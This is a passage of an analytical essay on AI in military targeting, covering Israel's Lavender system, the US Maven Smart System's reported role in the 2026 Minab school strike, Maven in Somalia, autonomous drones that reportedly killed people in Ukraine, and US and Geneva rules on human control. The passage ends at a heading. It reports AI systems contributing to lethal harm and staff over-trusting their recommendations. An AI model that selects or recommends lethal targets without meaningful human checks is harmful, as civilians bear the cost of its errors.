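GCHQ accepts her premise that it can be hard or impossible to understand how a deep neural network reached a particular prediction, though researchers are developing ways to explain such systems. But an inspector can test software without understanding how it works, as Israeli staff reportedly did when they checked several hundred names. People are not transparent either, since an analyst may give a sensible reason for a decision she really made out of fear. An inspector can at least question her about it and compare her answers with the evidence.

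Lavender suggests a stronger reply to Deeks, which is that secrecy may matter more than opaque software. An inspector could have objected, without understanding machine learning, to a threshold that fell when targets ran short, a 20-second check or an allowance of 15 civilian deaths. People made these choices and could have explained them in ordinary language. An inspector would have needed access to the orders during the campaign and the authority to stop it.

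Britain has given outsiders some access. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office can audit GCHQ's assessments of necessity and proportionality with help from a panel of technical experts, and people who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal. Muffy Calder, who wrote the CETaS study with two other researchers, chairs the panel, so she knows the system well but is not an outside critic of it.

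Even good inspectors may miss problems if they examine one program at a time. Janjeva and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor how automated systems feed into one another, because the combined effect can be worse than one would expect from assessing any single system. In the officers' account, one program marked a man, another signalled that he was home and a third estimated how many people were with him. Each might have seemed acceptable as an aid to an analyst, but if the first was wrong about him, the other two helped the army bomb the wrong house.

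## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Unlike Lavender's reported mistake of putting the wrong people on a target list, the mistake at Minab concerned a building. The evidence points strongly to the United States, whose forces were choosing targets with an AI-based program called the Maven Smart System.

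Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to troops. Its early software used computer vision to recognise objects such as vehicles in drone footage. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over, and its Maven Smart System gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and written reports on one screen. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. The Pentagon says commanders still decide on every strike, which makes Maven a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

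### The attack and the death toll

The school stood just inside the edge of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's military. When staff heard that the war had started, they began calling parents to collect their children. Many parents later said the attack came half an hour or less after that call. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in war, quotes a teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers when the first missile hit, at about 11:16. The second hit less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said it struck the prayer room, where the principal and a teacher had taken some of the surviving children.

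Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 180. Most of the higher figures date from the first days, when officials could not yet identify about 40 per cent of the bodies. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus. Airwars looked for independent evidence of each death and by October had identified at least 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. One paragraph of its record still gives an older minimum of 152.

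A UN fact-finding mission also put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, so this is the best-supported count. Some later reports still gave higher figures. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. Al-Monitor (2026) reported a UN panel's early statement that more than 160 *children* had died, which now looks too high.

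### From an old record to a missile

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so accounts of how the school became a target depend mostly on leaks. Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the internal review, gives the fullest account of Maven's part. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation and the UN mission's findings. The Decoder recounts a Los Angeles Times report about a warning that the military missed, and The Journal relays preliminary findings obtained by the New York Times. Bloomberg and the two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent investigations would be.

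| Step | What reportedly happened | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence | The building had once belonged to the Guard base, and American records still listed it as a Guard facility | Satellite images show the new walls and separate entrance; unnamed officials describe the records |
| A missed warning | Years earlier, an analyst noticed changes at the site, but the people planning strikes missed the note | The Los Angeles Times reported it from the unpublished inquiry |
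| Recommendation | Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day | Unnamed people involved in the review told Bloomberg |
| Human review | Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | The same Bloomberg investigation |
| Approval | A person approved the strike | Consistent with the Pentagon's general description of Maven, but nobody has published who approved it or what they saw |
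| Strike | Two American cruise missiles hit the school | The UN mission found this, and the preliminary American inquiry also blamed a US missile; President Trump disputes it |

Trump first suggested that Iran might have hit its own school, although Iran has no Tomahawk missiles. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that Israel was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. His testimony was not quite an admission, but an American strike fits the evidence much better than any other explanation.

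Early speculation centred on Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to The Decoder, Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that, based on the available findings, a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the school. Both reports could be true because Maven combines many programs and databases. Public accounts do not establish which of these put the school on the target list.

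### What a person's approval added

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He had no published finding to draw on. He is probably right, but it is less clear how much that person decided.

An officer who saw a recommendation from Maven and a database entry reading "Revolutionary Guard facility" might have thought that two sources agreed. If Maven had relied on the same entry, as Bloomberg's account suggests, the officer had only one source. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared recent satellite images with older ones.

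According to published accounts, the people who chose the target did not realise that it was a school, so they had no reason to consider whether destroying a Guard building was worth the lives of more than 100 children. Nobody seems to have asked Maven that question either. If those accounts are correct, the judgement that officers left to the system was whether the information about this building was good enough to justify bombing it.

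The answer to that question depends on how large a risk of error is acceptable and who should bear it, so the question isn't purely factual. If the military treats a record as valid until someone corrects it, the risk falls on whoever moves into the building. The default label on the Vincennes, "unidentified assumed hostile", similarly put the risk on airline passengers.

A commander could settle this in advance with a rule, such as no strikes on a building unless an analyst has examined new images of it in the past month. Software could enforce such a rule more reliably than a tired officer. Somebody would still have to decide whether the limit should be a month or a year, and accept that a stricter limit would leave some real military targets standing on the first day of a war.

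### Why nobody caught the mistake

The outdated record is the best-supported explanation for the strike, which probably would not have happened without it. But every large military has some outdated records. This one explains how the mistake started, but not why nobody noticed it before the launch, especially since Semafor says a fair amount of information about the school was public.

American forces have made similar mistakes without Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) begins with the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients. The American commander also called that bombing a mistake. This history supports Lawfare's argument that the main problem at Minab was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether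 or not that process included AI.

Staff cuts may have removed a check that could have worked. Bloomberg linked the absence of the civilian-harm specialists to cuts and to decisions about their team's role. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, reports that the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and that a government watchdog found it had not assessed the effects. This figure covers the whole department, so it doesn't show how many people the civilian-harm team lost. The office overseeing the responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled in February 2026, the month of the strike, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

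The specialists might have found the school. Unlike an analyst searching for military targets, they would have had a reason to look for one, and a walled yard with a separate entrance might have prompted them to check a map. But nobody outside the inquiry knows whether they would have reached this site among so many others.

The campaign was fast. According to Bloomberg, Maven reduced work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports Airwars' finding that the United States and Israel said they had hit more targets in the first 100 hours than the American-led coalition had hit in its first six months of bombing Islamic State. At that pace, spending an hour on one building delays many other strikes.

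Speed is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot crews, though, because those planning the Minab strike did not have to react to an incoming missile. The school was a fixed building, and the United States chose when to start the war. If checking a site takes an analyst an hour, an illustrative figure, 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. Some targets will have emerged at the last minute, but this building had been in the records for years.

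The remaining explanation is automation bias. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, whereas Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. The disagreement is partly about words, since trusting software too much is a human error. It also matters who the sources are, because officials who want to protect the program have a motive to blame its users, and officers who relied on it have the opposite motive.

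Critics often cite Maven's accuracy. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures justify caution, but they measure how well software recognises objects in images. A program that never confused a truck with a tank would still have recommended the school if it relied on the label in the database.

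The outdated record and the missing review could have caused the strike without any AI. Maven may have made it more likely by letting officers approve more targets with less time for each, and by making a doubtful entry look like a considered recommendation. The inquiry could help settle whether it did by publishing when the site was added to the target list, what the approving officer saw, whether anyone asked for a comparison of satellite images, and how many other targets the same officer approved that day.

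### The duty to check

The laws of war require more than an honest belief that a target is military. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and the matching customary rules, which bind the United States, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify the target. In a more general discussion of AI targeting, Just Security argues that American practice already falls short of this duty, partly because it has no clear standard for measuring compliance.

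"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which leaves room for argument. An army under attack may have to act on poor information, but at Minab the attackers had chosen the date, and the school was visible in satellite images and public sources. The length of the target list is also a weak defence, because the same military decided how long to make it. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council that the United States had apparently not taken all feasible precautions, and on the public evidence that seems right.

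The Protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a school is not contributing to military action. This presumption would have protected the children only if somebody had doubted the record. A recommendation that repeats a label as certain can keep people from doubting it, so the duty to verify matters more at Minab than the presumption does.

The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, that of directing an attack at a civilian object. A criminal court would apply a much higher standard than "reasonable grounds", and would also have to consider the reported explanation that the planners thought the building belonged to the Guard. Such a mistake would usually clear an individual, as with Heller's soldier who mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, but the state can still breach its duty to verify through carelessness.

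The Geneva Centre's *Urgent Debate on the Protection of Children and Education Institutions* (2026) likewise treats verification as a legal obligation, but notes that it remains unclear who in the chain of command is liable. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) concludes that the law of armed conflict requires forces to learn from the strike and reform.

### Using AI to check the targets

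Several of Central Command's reforms involve more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information to the process and tightened its review of targets before a strike.

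There is a good case for this. Software does well at the tedious work of comparing thousands of pairs of satellite images to find a new wall or gate. It might also have connected the analyst's old note to the target list, which the military's separate systems failed to do. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which reviewed thousands of incidents, suggests choosing such uses by studying how past mistakes happened. It gives the example of a pilot who connected information about a threat with the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. Failing to notice that a building has changed use since the last inspection is another specific mistake that engineers can design a check for.

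A check that can only raise objections also seems safer than a program that proposes targets, for the same reason that Arkin's governor is most attractive when it only forbids attacks. If the check raises a false alarm, an analyst wastes some time. But the benefit depends on how people respond to the flags. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian, and that the software flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the genuine military targets:

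| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites | 9 | 1 |
| Military sites | 99 | 891 |

In this invented example, analysts would have 108 flagged sites to examine instead of 1,000 and could save nine of the ten civilian sites, which would be a large improvement. But 11 of every 12 flags would be false alarms, and analysts under pressure might start dismissing them. The tenth civilian site would be in more danger than before if officers assumed that someone had cleared it because it wasn't flagged. Central Command has not published real figures.

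Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an outdated entry can remain after the software flags it. The check is not fully independent either, because the same system recommends targets and reviews the intelligence behind them. If both functions rely on the same false record, the review may confirm a mistaken recommendation. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could cause deadly mistakes.

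Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a disagreement between people who see AI as a way to reduce civilian deaths and those who think it cannot replace professional judgement. The two views are compatible in the case of Minab. Software could have flagged the new entrance, and a specialist with the authority to stop the strike could have asked what the building was for. The reported changes include a great deal of new software but no new civilian-harm specialists, which is a serious omission if the cuts contributed to the strike.

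One way to test the new checks would be to hide a few hundred known schools, clinics and disused bases in a realistic target list, with their old military labels, and give the list to officers working at wartime speed. One group would use the old version of Maven, another would use the new one, and a third would have a human civilian-harm team instead. The main measure would be how many schools each group approved as targets, rather than how many the software flagged.

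### Who has answered for the strike

As far as the public record shows, nobody had lost a post, been charged or been otherwise punished over Minab by early December 2026. The United States had not formally accepted responsibility. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction published by 95.5 WSB, cites an American official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site.

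The military opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end". In late June, Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don’t think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to a CNN report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

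In October, Representative Jason Crow wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking him to say by the 26th when the findings would be released. Two days after the letter, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by late October.

This is not the kind of responsibility gap that Sparrow described. The inquiry has interviewed service members involved in the strike, so the military evidently knows who many of them are. The public lacks an answer mainly because officials have not released one, however opaque Maven may be. Some of the people who most need to answer for the strike may not have carried it out, such as those who cut the civilian-harm team or set the pace of the first day. An inquiry that examined only the final approval could blame a junior officer for the lack of a check that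 senior officials had removed.

The Pentagon gave Maven long-term funding status and extended its use across the military while the investigation continued. Foreign Policy In Focus objects that a system designed to speed up attacks has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm. A temporary limit on daily targets would be one such requirement, and would give investigators time to find out whether the same fault affected other sites.

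### Maven's first years in Somalia

If Minab were an isolated mistake, it would show little about AI's overall effect on civilian deaths. The Somalia study mentioned earlier, published by the journalist Namir Shabibi with Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, covers a longer period. Shabibi used reporting by Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, to date the software's arrival at an airbase in Somalia to December 2017, then compared alleged American strikes in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The deaths per strike in the third row are calculated from the first two rows.

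| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. On that calculation, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and about 19 from the increase in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

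The study cannot show that AI caused the rise, and Shabibi does not claim that it can. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner explained on Democracy Now! that the new directive replaced rules requiring near certainty before a strike with the looser ones that applied in Afghanistan and Iraq. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Most of the "before" period fell under the strict rules and all of the "after" period under the looser ones, so deaths would probably have risen even without Maven.

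The figures also do not support the opposite claim, that AI made strikes more precise. Deaths per strike rose when advocates would have expected them to fall. Maven may have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more. A better comparison would begin in March 2017, so that the same rules applied throughout, and would separate strikes that used Maven from those that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and according to Newswav it may not be recording this. Jessica Dorsey, who has written about quantification in targeting, says that a state has a responsibility to know this.

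Even choosing Somalia as an early setting for Maven involved an ethical judgement. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there. That lower risk did not extend to Somali families living under the drones. The first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, although they had trained on footage from Somalia and may have done better there.

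One case from Syria gives clearer evidence of AI's part in an attack. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm labourers, and a third man, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

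The software apparently worked correctly at Barisha, since there really was a vehicle. A person treated the vehicle as a threat. But if Maven had not detected it, the three men might have driven home. Better detection can therefore increase civilian harm if commanders do not become equally good at identifying the people they find.

Shabibi's article contains no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson did not address the Somali figures but said that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen. The military has long disputed the number of civilians its strikes killed in Somalia. US Africa Command denied killing any until April 2019, when it acknowledged two deaths, according to PRI (2019). Amnesty International had by then documented 14 civilian casualties in just five strikes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers the campaign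 since 2007, puts civilian deaths at between 91 and 167, while the military has confirmed five.

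## Autonomous drones in Ukraine and the Geneva talks on human control

A person approved the strike at Minab, but in Ukraine both armies have reportedly tested drones that pick their own targets after launch, and at least two attacks by such drones reportedly killed people. Advocates often justify these weapons by their speed, but in Ukraine they also avoid two practical problems with piloted drones. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that drone pilots have become prime targets. Jamming can also cut a pilot's link to the drone.

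### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without a person choosing the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the killings during a test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked.

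The information comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that there was no video feed and that his company has not repeated the trial.

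Later accounts have sometimes treated this as established. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states as fact that at least two combatants died. That may be correct, but the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and the only source for the claim is Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker. The drones sent back no pictures, so someone must have established the deaths in another way, perhaps with a second drone watching the field. Kokhanovskyy had a commercial reason to promote his products, though admitting that the trial was a one-off does little to help sell them.

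### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer broke the story in the New York Times. Drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told him that operators had programmed the drone to fly to this station, and that once it got close, its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

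The headline of Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, says that a fully autonomous drone killed three civilians. That could be misleading, because the software apparently did not select them as targets. The drone was steering towards something else when it crashed.

The drone had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones flying together was transmitting. This silence does not prove autonomy, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also be silent. So would one steered through a fibre-optic cable, though investigators would probably have noticed the cable. The computer's memory, which the Russians had not encrypted, is stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials say it held terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack.

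Nobody outside Ukraine seems to have described that code from first-hand knowledge. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed they were its Jetson Orin model, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who co-wrote the proposal for a wider definition of autonomous weapons, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but such a computer could also be there only for navigation.

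Even the Ukrainian experts describe the drone in different ways. The city's air-defence commander compared it to the film *The Terminator*, while Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kushnikov's description fits the reported facts better. Still, the Zaporizhzhia case, which has named victims, wreckage and several witnesses, is much better documented than the one near Bakhmut.

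According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially fields no system that can select and attack targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with Kramer's report that both armies already use AI to guide drones over the "last mile", after a pilot has picked the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, also said that its forces were testing self-targeting systems in Crimea. Meduza had seen no reports of deaths from those tests. The claim that Ukraine fields no such system may still be technically true, since testing a weapon is not the same as fielding it.

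### A judgement made before launch

In both cases the software made a choice that a pilot would normally make, but people had already narrowed that choice a great deal.

| | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people chose | An area, a time, and a setting that attacked everything the drones found there | A particular petrol station, a time, and the kinds of object to attack |
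| What the drones could reportedly recognise | Targets of some kind, with no reported ability to tell a fighter from anyone else | Landmarks along the route, and objects such as propane tanks |
| What the software settled | Whom to hit and when | Which object at the station to hit |
| Who reportedly died | At least two Russian soldiers | Three civilians, none of them the intended target |

The Russian operators sent an explosive drone to a particular civilian filling station in a city, where customers were likely to be. They therefore chose more than a category, although Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they "selected a target category, not a victim". Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming such drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. Unless the station was supplying Ukrainian forces, which nobody has reported, it was not a lawful target.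 The attack would have been just as wrong if better software had guided the drone into the tanks instead of the wall.

The people who launched the drones near Bakhmut decided beforehand that it was acceptable to kill anyone found in that area during the flight. After that, the software only had to find targets. This delegated the choice of which soldiers died, but not the ethical judgement. People made that judgement once, in general terms, as they do when they set a limit on civilian deaths before anyone knows which building will be hit next.

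Whether one judgement at launch is enough depends on what can change before impact. Suppose a reconnaissance drone has watched a trench for an hour, and the attack drones then search 200 metres of it for ten minutes. The officer who launches them knows almost as much as she would watching live. If the drones could search a whole village until evening, a family might come home or a ceasefire might begin, and her decision would then cover people she had no chance to consider.

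Even the short flight is a serious problem, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A pilot who sees raised hands on a screen can turn the drone away, but by Kokhanovskyy's account, his drones would have attacked.

Artillery crews can't accept a surrender once a shell is in flight either, and artillery is lawful. Some experts told Kramer that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons, because an ordinary shell can't detect what it is about to hit. That is a good argument for a drone that can hold fire. A drone that attacks everything it finds lacks this advantage, and may be more dangerous than a shell to a wounded man in a ditch, whom a barrage might miss.

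Castellanos-Jankiewicz also uses the Zaporizhzhia deaths to argue that criminal law, which normally requires intent, cannot deal with such weapons. They are a poor example because deliberately attacking a civilian object is itself a war crime, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to kill these three people. Identifying and arresting the operators would be harder. His argument works better when a drone sent to attack military trucks hits a bus by mistake.

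Proving such a mistake could be difficult. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which makes violations easier to deny. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned much about the planning from an unencrypted computer, but an army that wanted to hide its choices could encrypt its computers.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that neither this version nor the original explains what level is appropriate. The requirement cannot always mean that a person must approve each attack, because the directive also allows autonomous weapons. An officer who chooses where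 and when the weapon operates might therefore be exercising enough judgement.

Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects the common belief that American policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, according to Lawfare, but sets out when one needs an extra review. That review has several stages:

1. **Before formal development**, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check that it will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. They also check that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets.
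2. **Before fielding**, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and all three officials must approve it again. They look for realistic tests, controls that trained operators can understand, adequate training and a completed legal review.
3. **After a substantial change** to the algorithms, the intended targets or the setting, the weapon needs both approvals again.

Armed forces wrote their procedures for hardware that rarely changes, and Small Wars Journal warns that a software update could greatly expand what a weapon does. The directive already requires new approvals for substantial updates, but someone must first notice that an update is substantial and report it.

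The directive's exemptions are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or software that is not part of a weapon, so it would presumably not have applied to Maven's recommendation of the school in Minab. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

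It is not obvious how the directive would classify the two Ukrainian cases. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but tanks in general do not. The Bakhmut drones attacked whatever they found, so they were clearly autonomous. The Zaporizhzhia drone's targets, the propane tanks at one named petrol station, are arguably a specific group. If so, the drone, which newspapers called fully autonomous, would count as semi-autonomous in the United States and would not need the senior review.

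The Bakhmut drones might have passed the review. They might have satisfied the limits on time and area, since a small drone can't fly for long. Without a link to the operator, it would be harder to meet the requirement that a weapon's controls give operators "transparent feedback on system status", but a reviewer who wanted the weapon could decide that information before launch was enough. The directive also requires minimizing failures, but only to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This resembles Simpson and Müller's tolerance level, but nobody has published what level is acceptable.

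Outsiders also can't check how strictly officials apply these standards. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review process. The public therefore does not know whether the process has ever stopped a weapon.

### The order to revise it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the wording above is from the 2023 version.

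The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, but it also says that the AI they adopt must be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, that definition would rule out a drone nobody can contact after launch. Officials could read it more loosely and count a correction made before the next flight as corrective action.

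A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hurried revision. Weaker testing could lead to friendly fire, as with the Patriot batteries in Iraq. Gallego also raised the less familiar risk that an enemy might trick a poorly tested American weapon into killing people in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation working on such weapons, had staff dedicated to civilian harm, a sensible question after the reports about missing specialists at Minab.

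The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with an outside regulator. If "appropriate" stays undefined, the department will both interpret the rule and judge whether its own weapons comply.

### What makes human control meaningful

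The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several terms used by other governments and NATO. NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while British documents use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control". The Cove also reports that 42 states supported "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. "Appropriate" lets each military decide how much control is enough, while "meaningful" suggests a minimum without specifying it.

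In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define that minimum with two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires at least one of those people to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and to recognise that they are morally responsible for those effects.

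Neither condition requires a person to approve every attack, and approval alone is not enough to meet them. The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names was in the loop, but he may not have understood how the software had scored them, and his approval did little to make the system responsive to reasons for sparing anyone.

One test of tracking is whether the Bakhmut drones would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. Suppose a Russian soldier had dropped his rifle and raised his hands, or a medic had arrived to carry away a wounded man. The people who launched the drones had good reasons, including legal ones, not to kill the soldier or the medic. If "everything it sees will be killed" was accurate, the drones would have attacked both. They would therefore fail the tracking condition, because their behaviour responded to the reason for attacking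 but to none of the reasons for holding fire.

The outcome would be better if there was no medic and nobody surrendered, but that would show that the operators had chosen the area well or been lucky, not that the drones were under control.

The drones come closer to meeting the tracing condition. Someone who knows that everything in the area will be dead understands the weapon's effects very clearly. But the condition also requires somebody to accept responsibility for those effects. Kokhanovskyy has spoken openly about the test, but his role was to supply the technology. The public does not know which officer authorised its use, and the government has not confirmed that anyone did.

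Improving a weapon on one condition may make it worse on the other. A drone that attacks everything is easy to understand. One that recognises surrender would probably need software trained on many examples of how people surrender, and Kramer notes that nobody can fully predict what such software will do. That drone would be more responsive to moral reasons, but the officer launching it would have a weaker grasp of how it might fail. She could reduce that problem by limiting it, before launch, to places and periods that engineers had tested.

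### The draft limits

Governments have discussed such limits for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target, the area, duration and scale of an attack, and the situations in which forces may use them. Earlier drafts by the convention's expert group contained similar restrictions.

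These limits suit drones without a link because they apply when a person can still make a decision. A ban on targeting people would have prohibited the Bakhmut test, while limits on area and duration might have allowed it if the drones searched a small area briefly. The Zaporizhzhia attack would have broken a rule restricting targets to military objects, but it appears to have broken the existing rule against attacking civilian objects too.

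Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds gaps in the expert group's latest report, from 2026. The report covers human control before and during an attack, but once an enemy jams a drone, the only human control left is the choices made before launch. He fears that operators could then escape liability because they never saw the target. The report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.

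Firm limits on area and time would partly solve the problem of holding operators responsible. It may be impossible to prove what an officer intended towards a person she never saw, but it is much easier to prove that she sent a drone to search for three hours when the rules allowed 20 minutes. The army would have to keep launch records, and someone outside it would need the power to demand them.

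### The November conference in Geneva

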